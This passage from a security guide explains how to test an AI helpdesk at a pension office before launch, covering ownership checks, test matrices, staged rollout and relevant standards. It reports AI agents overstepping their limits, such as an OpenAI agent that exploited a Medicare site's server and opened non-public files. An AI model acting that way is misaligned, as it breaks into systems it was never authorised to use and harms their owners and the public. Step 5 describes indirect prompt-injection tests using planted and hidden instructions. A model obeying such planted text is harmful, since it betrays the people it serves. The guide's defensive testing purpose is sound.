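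An ownership check in the backend avoids most of this problem, because rewording a request 300 times doesn't change whose file the request is for. The check may still contain a bug.

### Old flaws are becoming cheaper to find

The pension office's summary function has caused no trouble so far because nobody has examined it closely. That used to take a skilled person hours, and few attackers would put that much work into an obscure old system, but AI agents are reducing the work required.

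On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened through emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found that it could run commands on the server through the site's public reporting interface without logging in.

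The agent read parts of the program's internal files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government confirmed the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, other personal information or credentials, so the damage appears to have been slight. But the agent had gone straight to the server, a route that guardrails in a chat window don't cover.

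The agency started investigating only after OpenAI told it about the flaw. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, and the agency's security team didn't pick up the email for almost 36 hours.

In late September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported similar behaviour towards US government sites in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*. Days later, ABC News published *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). Earlier, in February, an agent from the start-up CodeWall had found 22 functions behind McKinsey's assistant that were open to anyone, but that agent was built to find flaws.

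The Medicare agent found a serious flaw while working on something else, which suggests that operators can no longer assume an old system is safe because nobody would bother to attack it. But these incidents don't measure how much easier it has become to find a flaw. The few known break-ins are a tiny fraction of billions of runs, although most of those runs probably had no reason to go near a government website. Outsiders using a public model may also run into refusals that the internal agent didn't have.

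If easier searching for flaws raised the pension office's website risk from 10% to 30%, the total risk, including the chat, would rise from 11.8% to 31.4%, even if nothing changed at the office. Better guardrails could remove at most 1.4 percentage points of that.

### When the claim does hold

The assistant can be part of a safer system, but the office has to make most of the fixes outside the chat. An ownership check in the summary function would close that hole for both the website and the chat. The office would also have to switch off old pages and functions that nobody needs. The reset function should send links only to the address on file, no matter who uses it, so that a clerk can't make an exception for a convincing stranger on the phone.

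If all this works, W and C are close to empty, apart from flaws that nobody has found yet. That leaves the phones, and here the assistant can make a difference of its own. Suppose 60 clerks answer calls, each can open every file, and each has a 1% chance per year of giving an impostor someone's details. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

If the chat handles enough questions that 20 clerks can answer the remaining calls, and the office withdraws the other 40 clerks' access, the chance falls to about 18%. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because the remaining clerks would get the cases the assistant couldn't resolve, including people locked out of their accounts, and those are the calls an impostor would make.

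The improvement depends on withdrawing the clerks' access. If the 40 clerks move to other work but keep their old logins, they can still open every file, and an impostor can still deceive them. The assistant must also have less access than the clerks it replaces, which rules out using the archiving program's service account.

Outside support staff need the same scrutiny. Bloomberg Government's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026) reports on lawsuits over a breach at the school software company PowerSchool that affected about 50 million people. The plaintiffs allege that the company moved security work to contractors abroad, whose tools could bypass consent procedures and reach school districts' protected computers. If an assistant takes over a contractor's work, the organisation should cancel the contractor's access on the same day.

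Once an office has done all this, guardrails are a useful second layer. They might stop the assistant from revealing a stranger's bank details if the ownership check has a bug, and a burst of refusals can warn the office that someone is probing the system. But an ordinary web form in front of the same backend would protect the records about as well. The vendor could fairly answer that the office would never have found the money to repair its backend without the helpdesk project. That is probably true in many organisations, but the pension office has budgeted for guardrails and not for repairs.

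### What Massachusetts has promised

Official assurances about an AI tool can be accurate without covering the systems that hold the records. In February 2026, Massachusetts announced that it would be the first US state to deploy a ChatGPT-based assistant across its whole executive branch, which has about 40,000 employees. The tool is for staff, unlike the pension office's public helpdesk, but those employees handle tax records, medical histories and benefits files for more than seven million residents.

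Smith (2026) wrote about the subject again in October, after the recent AI hacking incidents, in *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*. State officials maintained that residents' data was safe, while advocates had concerns and lawmakers were considering new privacy and AI bills.

The state's assurances are fairly specific. Jason Snyder, its technology secretary, had earlier told CommonWealth Beacon that the contract required OpenAI to keep the data in Massachusetts and barred it from training models on that data. He also said employees' prompts were private, even from their managers, and the state regularly checked whether the protections worked in practice. On its web page *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant*, the state also describes the workspace as "walled-off" and says the vendor's controls have passed a thorough review.

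| Assurance | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No training on state data | Residents' details ending up in a public model | Who can open the original records |
| Data stays in Massachusetts | Storage in places the state hasn't approved | Intruders who connect from elsewhere |
| Prompts are private | Curious colleagues and managers | Misuse by the employee who writes the prompts |
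| Reviewed vendor controls | Weak security at OpenAI | Flaws in the agencies' own databases and websites |

The promises in the first column are useful, as Notion's customers learned when intruders reached their chats at a supplier, but they cover only OpenAI and the chat workspace. If a benefits website has a missing ownership check, a stranger can read residents' files through that website even if all four promises are kept. The state doesn't claim in these statements that ChatGPT makes the old systems safer, but a reader could easily take "resident data is safe" to mean that.

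Some of the assurances are also narrower than they sound. According to *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees*, the tool does not learn from what employees type, but its memory feature may keep specific details from earlier conversations. The state logs activity, but reviews those logs only when needed and through formal procedures. This is reasonable protection for employees, but it means the logs will help investigate a leak someone has already noticed and do little to reveal one that nobody has. When Snyder spoke to CommonWealth Beacon, the separate workspace for regulated health data was still in development.

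Snyder also argued that a leak would be "a public embarrassment" for OpenAI. The company has a strong reason to be careful, but so did Meta and McKinsey.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the promises. In February, Action Network's *Tell Gov. Healey* objected that residents couldn't judge how OpenAI would handle sensitive data because the state had not released the contract. The ChatGPT workspace's protections also don't cover recordings or transcripts made elsewhere. The Shoestring (2026) reports that a different AI system may be listening when residents phone the state about food benefits.

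A bill before the Massachusetts Legislature on buying AI systems includes a related argument, that a demonstration under conditions the maker chose doesn't show how the system will behave under the state's own conditions of use. The pension office's vendor, for example, might demonstrate its helpdesk on a new database with ten invented members, correct permissions and no old functions. Even if the assistant refused every improper request in that demonstration, the office would learn nothing about its own summary function.

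## What a security review should cover before launch

To catch the faulty summary function, the review has to run on the pension office's own backend, with its old functions and untidy permissions. For this, the office needs a security tester, a developer who knows the old code and a senior clerk who knows who is entitled to see which file. The review has six steps. The first two would be worth doing even without an AI helpdesk, and they come first because their results determine what the office can safely connect to the assistant.

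### Step 1: List everything the assistant will touch

The list should contain every data store, backend function, credential and vendor that the assistant will use, directly or through another program. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires an inventory of this kind, including the connections between the items. At the pension office, an indexing program connects the chat server to the shared drive, and its account can read all 60,000 documents. The server and the drive would look harmless on a list that left this program out.

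The office notes who is responsible for each item, what it can access and who can switch it off. Copies count as separate items, so the transcript store, its nightly backup and the contractor's copy each get their own line.

A list written from memory will leave out whatever people have forgotten, such as the test account that Paradox.ai abandoned in 2019. The office should therefore check the list against its logs and a scan from outside the network. The database log shows which accounts logged in during the past year, and the web server's log shows which functions received requests. The scan shows which machines outsiders can reach. Fowler recommended such scans after finding the open Sears databases.

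The list should also include every unresolved finding from earlier tests, audits and complaints. The pension office has no findings because nobody has ever tested its backend. Its entry should read "never tested", because "no known flaws" would falsely reassure whoever approves the launch.

### Step 2: Test the old backend without the assistant

The main tool for this step is an authorisation test matrix, a table listing every combination of user type, record type and backend function. For each combination, the senior clerk writes down whether the backend should allow or deny the request. The tester then makes the request and compares the result with the clerk's entry. The clerk's entries reflect who owns which file, which is information an automatic scanner doesn't have.

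The tester works on a copy of the system with the live system's code and permissions but only invented members. They include a bus driver, a neighbour, a widow with a registered right to her late spouse's file, and a guardian whose right ended last month. The tester logs in as each one and calls the functions without going through the web pages.

The tester has to call the password reset function from inside the office's network, where the chat server will be. The network accepts calls to that function only from the office's own machines, so it would look safe from outside.

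| Who makes the request | Request | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | Summary of own file | Allow | Allow |
| Bus driver | Summary of the neighbour's file | Deny | **Allow** |
| Widow | Summary of the late spouse's file | Allow | Allow |
| Former guardian | Summary of the former ward's file | Deny | **Allow** |
| Person without a login | Summary of the driver's file | Deny | Deny |
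| Person without a login | Reset link for the driver, to the address on file | Allow | Allow |
| Person without a login | Reset link for the driver, to a new address | Deny | **Allow** |

The missing ownership check in the summary function causes the first two mismatches. The last one shows that the reset function never compares the email addresses. The widow's row passes now only because the function lets everyone in. It becomes useful after the repair, when an overly strict check might lock her out.

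The full matrix is much larger. With 8 kinds of user, 6 kinds of record and 40 functions, it has

8 × 6 × 40 = 1,920 cells

A script that makes one request a second can finish them in 32 minutes. Filling in the expected answers could take the clerk a week or two, and people will disagree about some cells, such as whether a clerk may open the file of a colleague who is also a member. If the office has no rule, the developers have probably chosen one without telling anyone.

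An ownership check is ordinary code and normally gives the same result each time, so one attempt per cell is usually enough. After the repairs, the office should run the whole matrix again, because a change to one function can break another. The office can also run the script every night.

The matrix finds missing permission checks but not SQL injection, outdated software or a default password, so the office also needs an ordinary penetration test, in which a hired tester attacks the system as an intruder would. OWASP's list of web application risks is a reasonable starting point. According to CPO Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, the leading categories in the 2025 edition after broken access control are security misconfigurations and supply chain problems.

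### Step 3: Remove what the assistant doesn't need

The office can decide what the assistant needs by looking at what members ask. Suppose that, of 1,000 recent phone calls, 400 were about a payment, 250 about a forgotten password, 200 about forms and rules, 100 about a new address or bank account, and 50 about anything else. The payment-history function and the leaflets would be enough for the 600 calls about payments, forms and rules, so the assistant could handle those without access to medical reports or case notes and without permission to change anything.

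For each function and data store on the list, the office checks which of these calls the assistant needs it to answer. If no call requires it, the assistant doesn't get access. The office withholds the summary function for this reason, since members can already see their own address and bank account on the website.

The office still has to repair the summary function because the website uses it. Testing therefore comes before removal. If the office had first cut the list to what the assistant needs and tested only what was left, the summary function would never have appeared in the matrix.

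ETSI requires that an AI system get only the permissions on other systems that its functions need. OWASP calls granting more than that "excessive agency" and ranks it third on its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The office has to revoke the unneeded permissions themselves. If it only deletes a tool from the model's list and leaves the archiving program's password on the chat server, anyone who breaks into that server can still open every file.

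The 250 password calls should be the last to move to the chat, if they move at all, because in those calls the system has the least information about who is asking. They are also the calls the office will most want to move, because they are repetitive and expensive.

### Step 4: Repeat the matrix through the chat

The tester now makes the same requests in the chat window, for the functions that remain. The answer on the screen isn't enough to judge the result. Suppose the driver asks for the neighbour's payment history and the assistant politely refuses. The tester has to look in the logs for the reason:

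- If the backend received the request and denied it, the cell passes.
- If the model never made the tool call, the test has shown nothing about the backend, and another wording may get a different result.
- If the backend returned the figures and a filter removed them from the answer, the cell fails, because the filter acted too late.

To test the cells in which the model refuses, the developer can temporarily replace the model with a small script that sends the chat server any tool call the tester chooses. The script imitates a model that an attacker controls completely. If the backend still denies every forbidden request, the protection of members' records doesn't depend on the model's judgement. This is probably the most useful test in the review, and it requires no skill at prompt injection.

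The tester should also use the real model, because it can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. It might confuse two members with the same surname, or keep using a driver's figures after the driver has logged out and a spouse has logged in on the same computer. If 120 cells remain and the tester tries five wordings of each, running every wording five times, the test takes 3,000 conversations. A script can run them in about four hours if each takes five seconds.

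The test for the clerks' assistant uses documents instead of members' records. Its expected answers must come from the office's rules about who should see each document. If someone copies them from the drive's access lists, the expected answer for the divorce spreadsheet will be "allow" for all staff, and the test will pass without catching the error.

### Step 5: Attack the connected system

Next, the tester tries indirect prompt injection through every field that outsiders can write to, including the enquiry form and the reference line of a bank transfer. Some test documents should contain text that people can't see.

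In each field, the tester plants an instruction to do something harmless but forbidden, such as looking up a second invented member. Another tester, acting as a clerk, then asks an ordinary question about the file. The assistant fails if it makes the forbidden tool call or if any data reaches a server the testers control. In some tests, the planted text should claim only that the caller has already proved their identity, and the assistant fails if it repeats that claim as fact.

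The tester then edits the conversation in the browser by changing one of the assistant's earlier replies, deleting another and putting in the identifier of someone else's conversation. The server should reject or ignore these changes.

A tester can easily check for unsafe display without a malicious script by asking the assistant to put HTML bold tags around a word. If the tags appear on the screen, the chat window is treating the answer as text. If the word turns bold, the window is interpreting at least some HTML, and the tester has to find out what else it accepts. The screens where clerks read conversations need the same check.

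To check the transcript store, the tester logs in as one member and requests another member's conversation by its number, then tries to reach the store from outside the network without logging in. Someone should also sit with a support worker at the contractor and check what that person can open. Fowler found that the Sears logs exposed the chatbot's internal logic along with customers' details, so the tester should check whether the store also contains the office's standing instructions.

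#### Who should run the tests

ETSI requires the organisation that runs an AI system to test it before launch, but only recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The pension office should follow the recommendation. The contractor that built the chat server has little reason to look hard for its own mistakes, and it may miss the same things again.

The office should also check the scope of the testing it is buying. OWASP's *AI security testing* concentrates on attacks against AI systems and leaves out conventional penetration testing because many other resources cover it. That scope is sensible for a guide, but a customer who orders a similar service might receive a long report on the model's refusals and nothing about the functions behind the model. Such a test could have found no problems with McHire's chatbot and missed the flaws that exposed the applicants' records.

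### Step 6: Check that somebody will notice

A drill is the best way to test monitoring, because many organisations have logs that nobody reads. A tester logs in as an invented member, without warning the staff on duty, and requests 50 other members' files through the chat. The backend should deny all 50. The office measures how long it takes for an alarm to go off and for someone to look at it. The tester also requests password links for several invented members, all to the same new address, and notes which attempt the rate limit blocks.

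The review should also include a shutdown drill, preferably on a Sunday. The person on duty turns off the chat and cancels the contractor's access. The tester then checks that old tokens no longer work and that any backend function built for the chat is closed. ETSI requires the organisation to have a tested incident plan, and recommends being able to return to a "known good state". For the helpdesk, this means keeping earlier versions of the standing instructions, the retrieval index and the software, and a log of who changed the instructions.

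Outsiders found many of the known flaws in systems like this one, so they need to be able to reach the office. ETSI requires a published policy on how to report a flaw. The policy could ask researchers to stop as soon as they see one stranger's record, and promise not to take legal action against those who comply. The office can then test the process by sending itself a report from a private address on a Friday evening to see who answers. Eurostar's handling of such a report is the example to avoid. ServiceNow, by contrast, publicly credited Aaron Costello with finding its flaw, according to The Hacker News.

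Organisations also have a legal reason to respond quickly, because Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, normally gives them 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the authorities. The vendor contract should therefore set a deadline for the vendor to tell the office about its own breaches.

### What a clean test proves

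Suppose the testers make 300 attempts at prompt injection and none succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual way to find an upper limit for p is to ask which value would make a clean result quite unlikely, with a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

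p ≈ 3/n

If 300 test attacks all fail, the office can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 300 attempts would probably succeed at least once.

If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the limit rises to about 1.6%, but the office will learn more from reading that conversation than from the new percentage.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often not true of real tests. If the testers used 10 wordings and repeated each 30 times, they learned a good deal about those 10 but have only 10 examples from which to judge whether an eleventh would work. For n = 10, the exact formula gives a limit of 26%, and even that holds only if attackers choose their wordings from the same pool as the testers, so a clean result can't rule out kinds of attack that nobody tried.

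A team can also easily get a clean result by accident. Suppose the true success rate is 1%, and after each failed test the team adjusts the standing instructions in a way that makes no difference. Each new run of 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of being clean. After 14 runs, the chance that at least one has been clean is about 50%. The team would then probably report the clean run and believe its final adjustment had worked. To avoid this, the office should ask for the results of every run, including those before the final adjustment.

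The limit of 3/n is useful for faults that a helpdesk can tolerate occasionally, such as filing an enquiry under the wrong heading, but it is a poor basis for protecting medical reports. To protect those, the office should rely on the backend's checks, which the tester can examine with forced tool calls.

### Launching in stages

The office can launch in stages. In the first stage, the assistant only answers questions about public information, using an index of approved leaflets and circulars. It has no connection to the backend, so even an attacker who fully controls the model can't use it to open a member's file. The transcript store still has to be ready for this stage, because members will type in their member numbers and illnesses even if nobody asks for them.

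This stage lets the office find out fairly safely what people ask, how often the filters get in the way and whether staff react to alarms. It also fits the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to keep AI agents to low-risk tasks.

In the second stage, members can log in and read their own records. The office might begin with 2,000 volunteers, or 0.5% of its members. A small trial limits how many people can exploit a flaw, but not how many records they can reach, so the office has to finish the matrix before the trial starts.

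Changes come last, starting with those that are easy to reverse. For a new postal address, the office can write to the old one and wait a few days before the change takes effect. A new bank account also needs fresh proof of identity outside the chat. Password recovery comes last of all, because a mistake there gives someone else control of the whole account.

#### Which findings block a stage

A finding should block a stage if it would let someone read or change a record they have no right to, through any part of the system that the stage uses. It doesn't matter whether the testers managed it 50 times or once. At the pension office, the five old weaknesses block different features:

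| Weakness | What has to wait | What the office must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Summary function without an ownership check | Members reading their records | Add the check for both website and chat |
| Service account that opens every file | Members reading their records | Give the assistant user-bound credentials instead |
| 1,200 documents open to all staff by mistake | The clerks' document search | Correct the access lists or leave those folders out |
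| Strangers' messages in members' files | The clerks' file summaries | Keep outsiders' text away from any model that has tools |
| Reset function that accepts any address | Password recovery in the chat | Compare the addresses inside the function |

The reset flaw could affect even the first stage if the chat server is on the office's network, because it can call the reset function from there. Until the flaw is fixed, the office should run the server elsewhere or block its access to the function.

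Other findings can wait. An assistant that reveals its standing instructions does little harm if they contain no secrets. Nor does one that users can persuade to write their homework, if there is a spending limit. An unsafe display can't wait, because a later feature may let it affect other users. Every postponed finding needs a named person responsible for fixing it and a deadline, and if the deadline passes without a fix, the next stage doesn't start. Otherwise the finding may stay open for months, as the faults in the Indian election app did.

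The summary function is a harder case than the table suggests. Its flaw is already exposed on the website, so the office should repair it at once, whatever happens to the helpdesk. The first stage, the leaflet assistant, doesn't use the function, so delaying that stage would protect nobody. But the office may fund the repair only if a launch depends on it, so a manager who wants the flaw fixed might reasonably refuse to approve any stage until it is.

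### When to review again

A review describes the system on the day of the test, and an AI helpdesk changes often. Most changes need only some of the steps:

- A new tool, or a change to an old backend function, calls for both matrices again.
- A new model or new standing instructions call for the chat matrix and the injection tests, but the backend results still hold.
- A new document collection calls for a check of its access lists and fresh searches by the testers.
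- A new form, upload or message channel calls for injection tests through that route.
- A new way of logging in, or a new vendor, calls for the whole review, starting with the list.

A security incident or a newly published attack on a similar product should also trigger a review. If none of these happens, a yearly review seems a sensible minimum.

Changes to the old system are the easiest to miss. A developer who adds a field to the pension website may not know that the assistant reads the same table. Running the backend matrix every night would catch many such mistakes, but only if someone adds new functions to it.

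The vendor may also change the model without the office noticing. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version, test its security again, and help customers prepare, for example with early access. These are recommendations, so the office should write them into its contract, along with a right to stay on the old version until it finishes its own tests.

### Standards and legal duties

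No single document covers all six steps, and several of the relevant ones changed in 2026. OWASP's 2025 list for web applications is still current, but OWASP (2026) replaced its 2025 list for language-model applications on 3 August. According to SC Media, prompt injection is first again, followed by sensitive information disclosure. The new list also includes improper output handling, which covers the unsafe display of answers, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which matter for the retrieval index.

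None of the ten headings names a missing ownership check in an old backend. An office that worked only from this list would start with prompt injection and might never test its summary function. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection kept the top spot although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Practitioners may be right about what is coming, but the small number of incidents so far is a good reason to use the web list first.

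OWASP has a separate top ten list of risks for AI agents, released in December 2025, which becomes important once the assistant can make changes (OWASP, 2025). The first risk on the list is attacks that redirect an agent's goal through hidden instructions. OWASP's AI Testing Guide adds test procedures for the application, model, infrastructure and data. On 2 September, OWASP also presented an Agent Control Standard for securing AI agents (OWASP, 2026).

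The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP is probably the most practical of these documents to use in a contract. Version 1.0 contains 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters. One requirement is that an agent's credentials change on a defined schedule. Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 2 is for systems that process personal data, and level 3 is for regulated industries and valuable targets, among others. The pension office needs at least level 2, and its medical reports are a good reason to choose level 3.

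NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already applies to old backends. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says that the security of AI systems is "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure they run on, and that organisations can manage both with similar methods. NIST is therefore writing overlays, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to particular kinds of AI system. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) scheduled the first drafts for public comment by mid-2026 and the final versions for 2027. The project seems to be running late. On 20 October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast or classify, and had no overlays for chat assistants or agents.

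Two other NIST documents are also drafts. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists comments on it as under review. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. This classification could help the office and its testers use the same name for each attack. An office that wants to launch this winter can work with the existing catalogue and shouldn't wait for the rest.

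ETSI's standard is finished, and the current version dates from December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard assigns duties by role. The pension office would be the system operator, the contractor would be the developer, and whoever controls the permissions on members' files would be the data custodian. An organisation can have several roles.

| Document | Steps it helps with most | What it leaves out |
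|---|---|---|
| OWASP web list (2025) | 2 | Attacks through a language model |
| OWASP language-model list (2026) | 3, 4 and 5 | Tests of the old backend |
| OWASP agent list (2025) | 3, 4 and 5 | The old website and its functions |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | 4 and 5 | The office's own rules on who may see which file |
| OWASP verification standard (1.0) | 3 to 6 | How to weigh risks and decide what blocks a launch |
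| NIST control overlays | None yet for chat assistants | Most of the planned volumes |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (2025) | 1, 3, 5 and 6 | Detailed test cases, and data protection law beyond a brief mention |

These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. If the pension office is in the EU, Article 35 of the GDPR also requires it to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The article specifically lists large-scale processing of health data. With 400,000 members and a chat in which people describe their illnesses, the office would struggle to argue that it is exempt.

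The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, evaluate the risks to the people concerned and set out measures to address them. The office must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seek the views of members or their representatives. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes, as it usually will when the launch moves from one stage to the next.

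The security review and the impact assessment complement each other. Article 35 doesn't prescribe any particular test, so an office could write a polished assessment that describes an ownership check nobody has tried. The matrix can show that only the right clerks can open a transcript, but not whether the office had a good reason to keep it for two years. The list from step 1 can be the first draft of the assessment's description, and the test results show which of the promised measures work.

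If the assessment finds a high risk that the office can't reduce, Article 36 requires the office to consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this by six, so the office can't leave the assessment until the week before launch.
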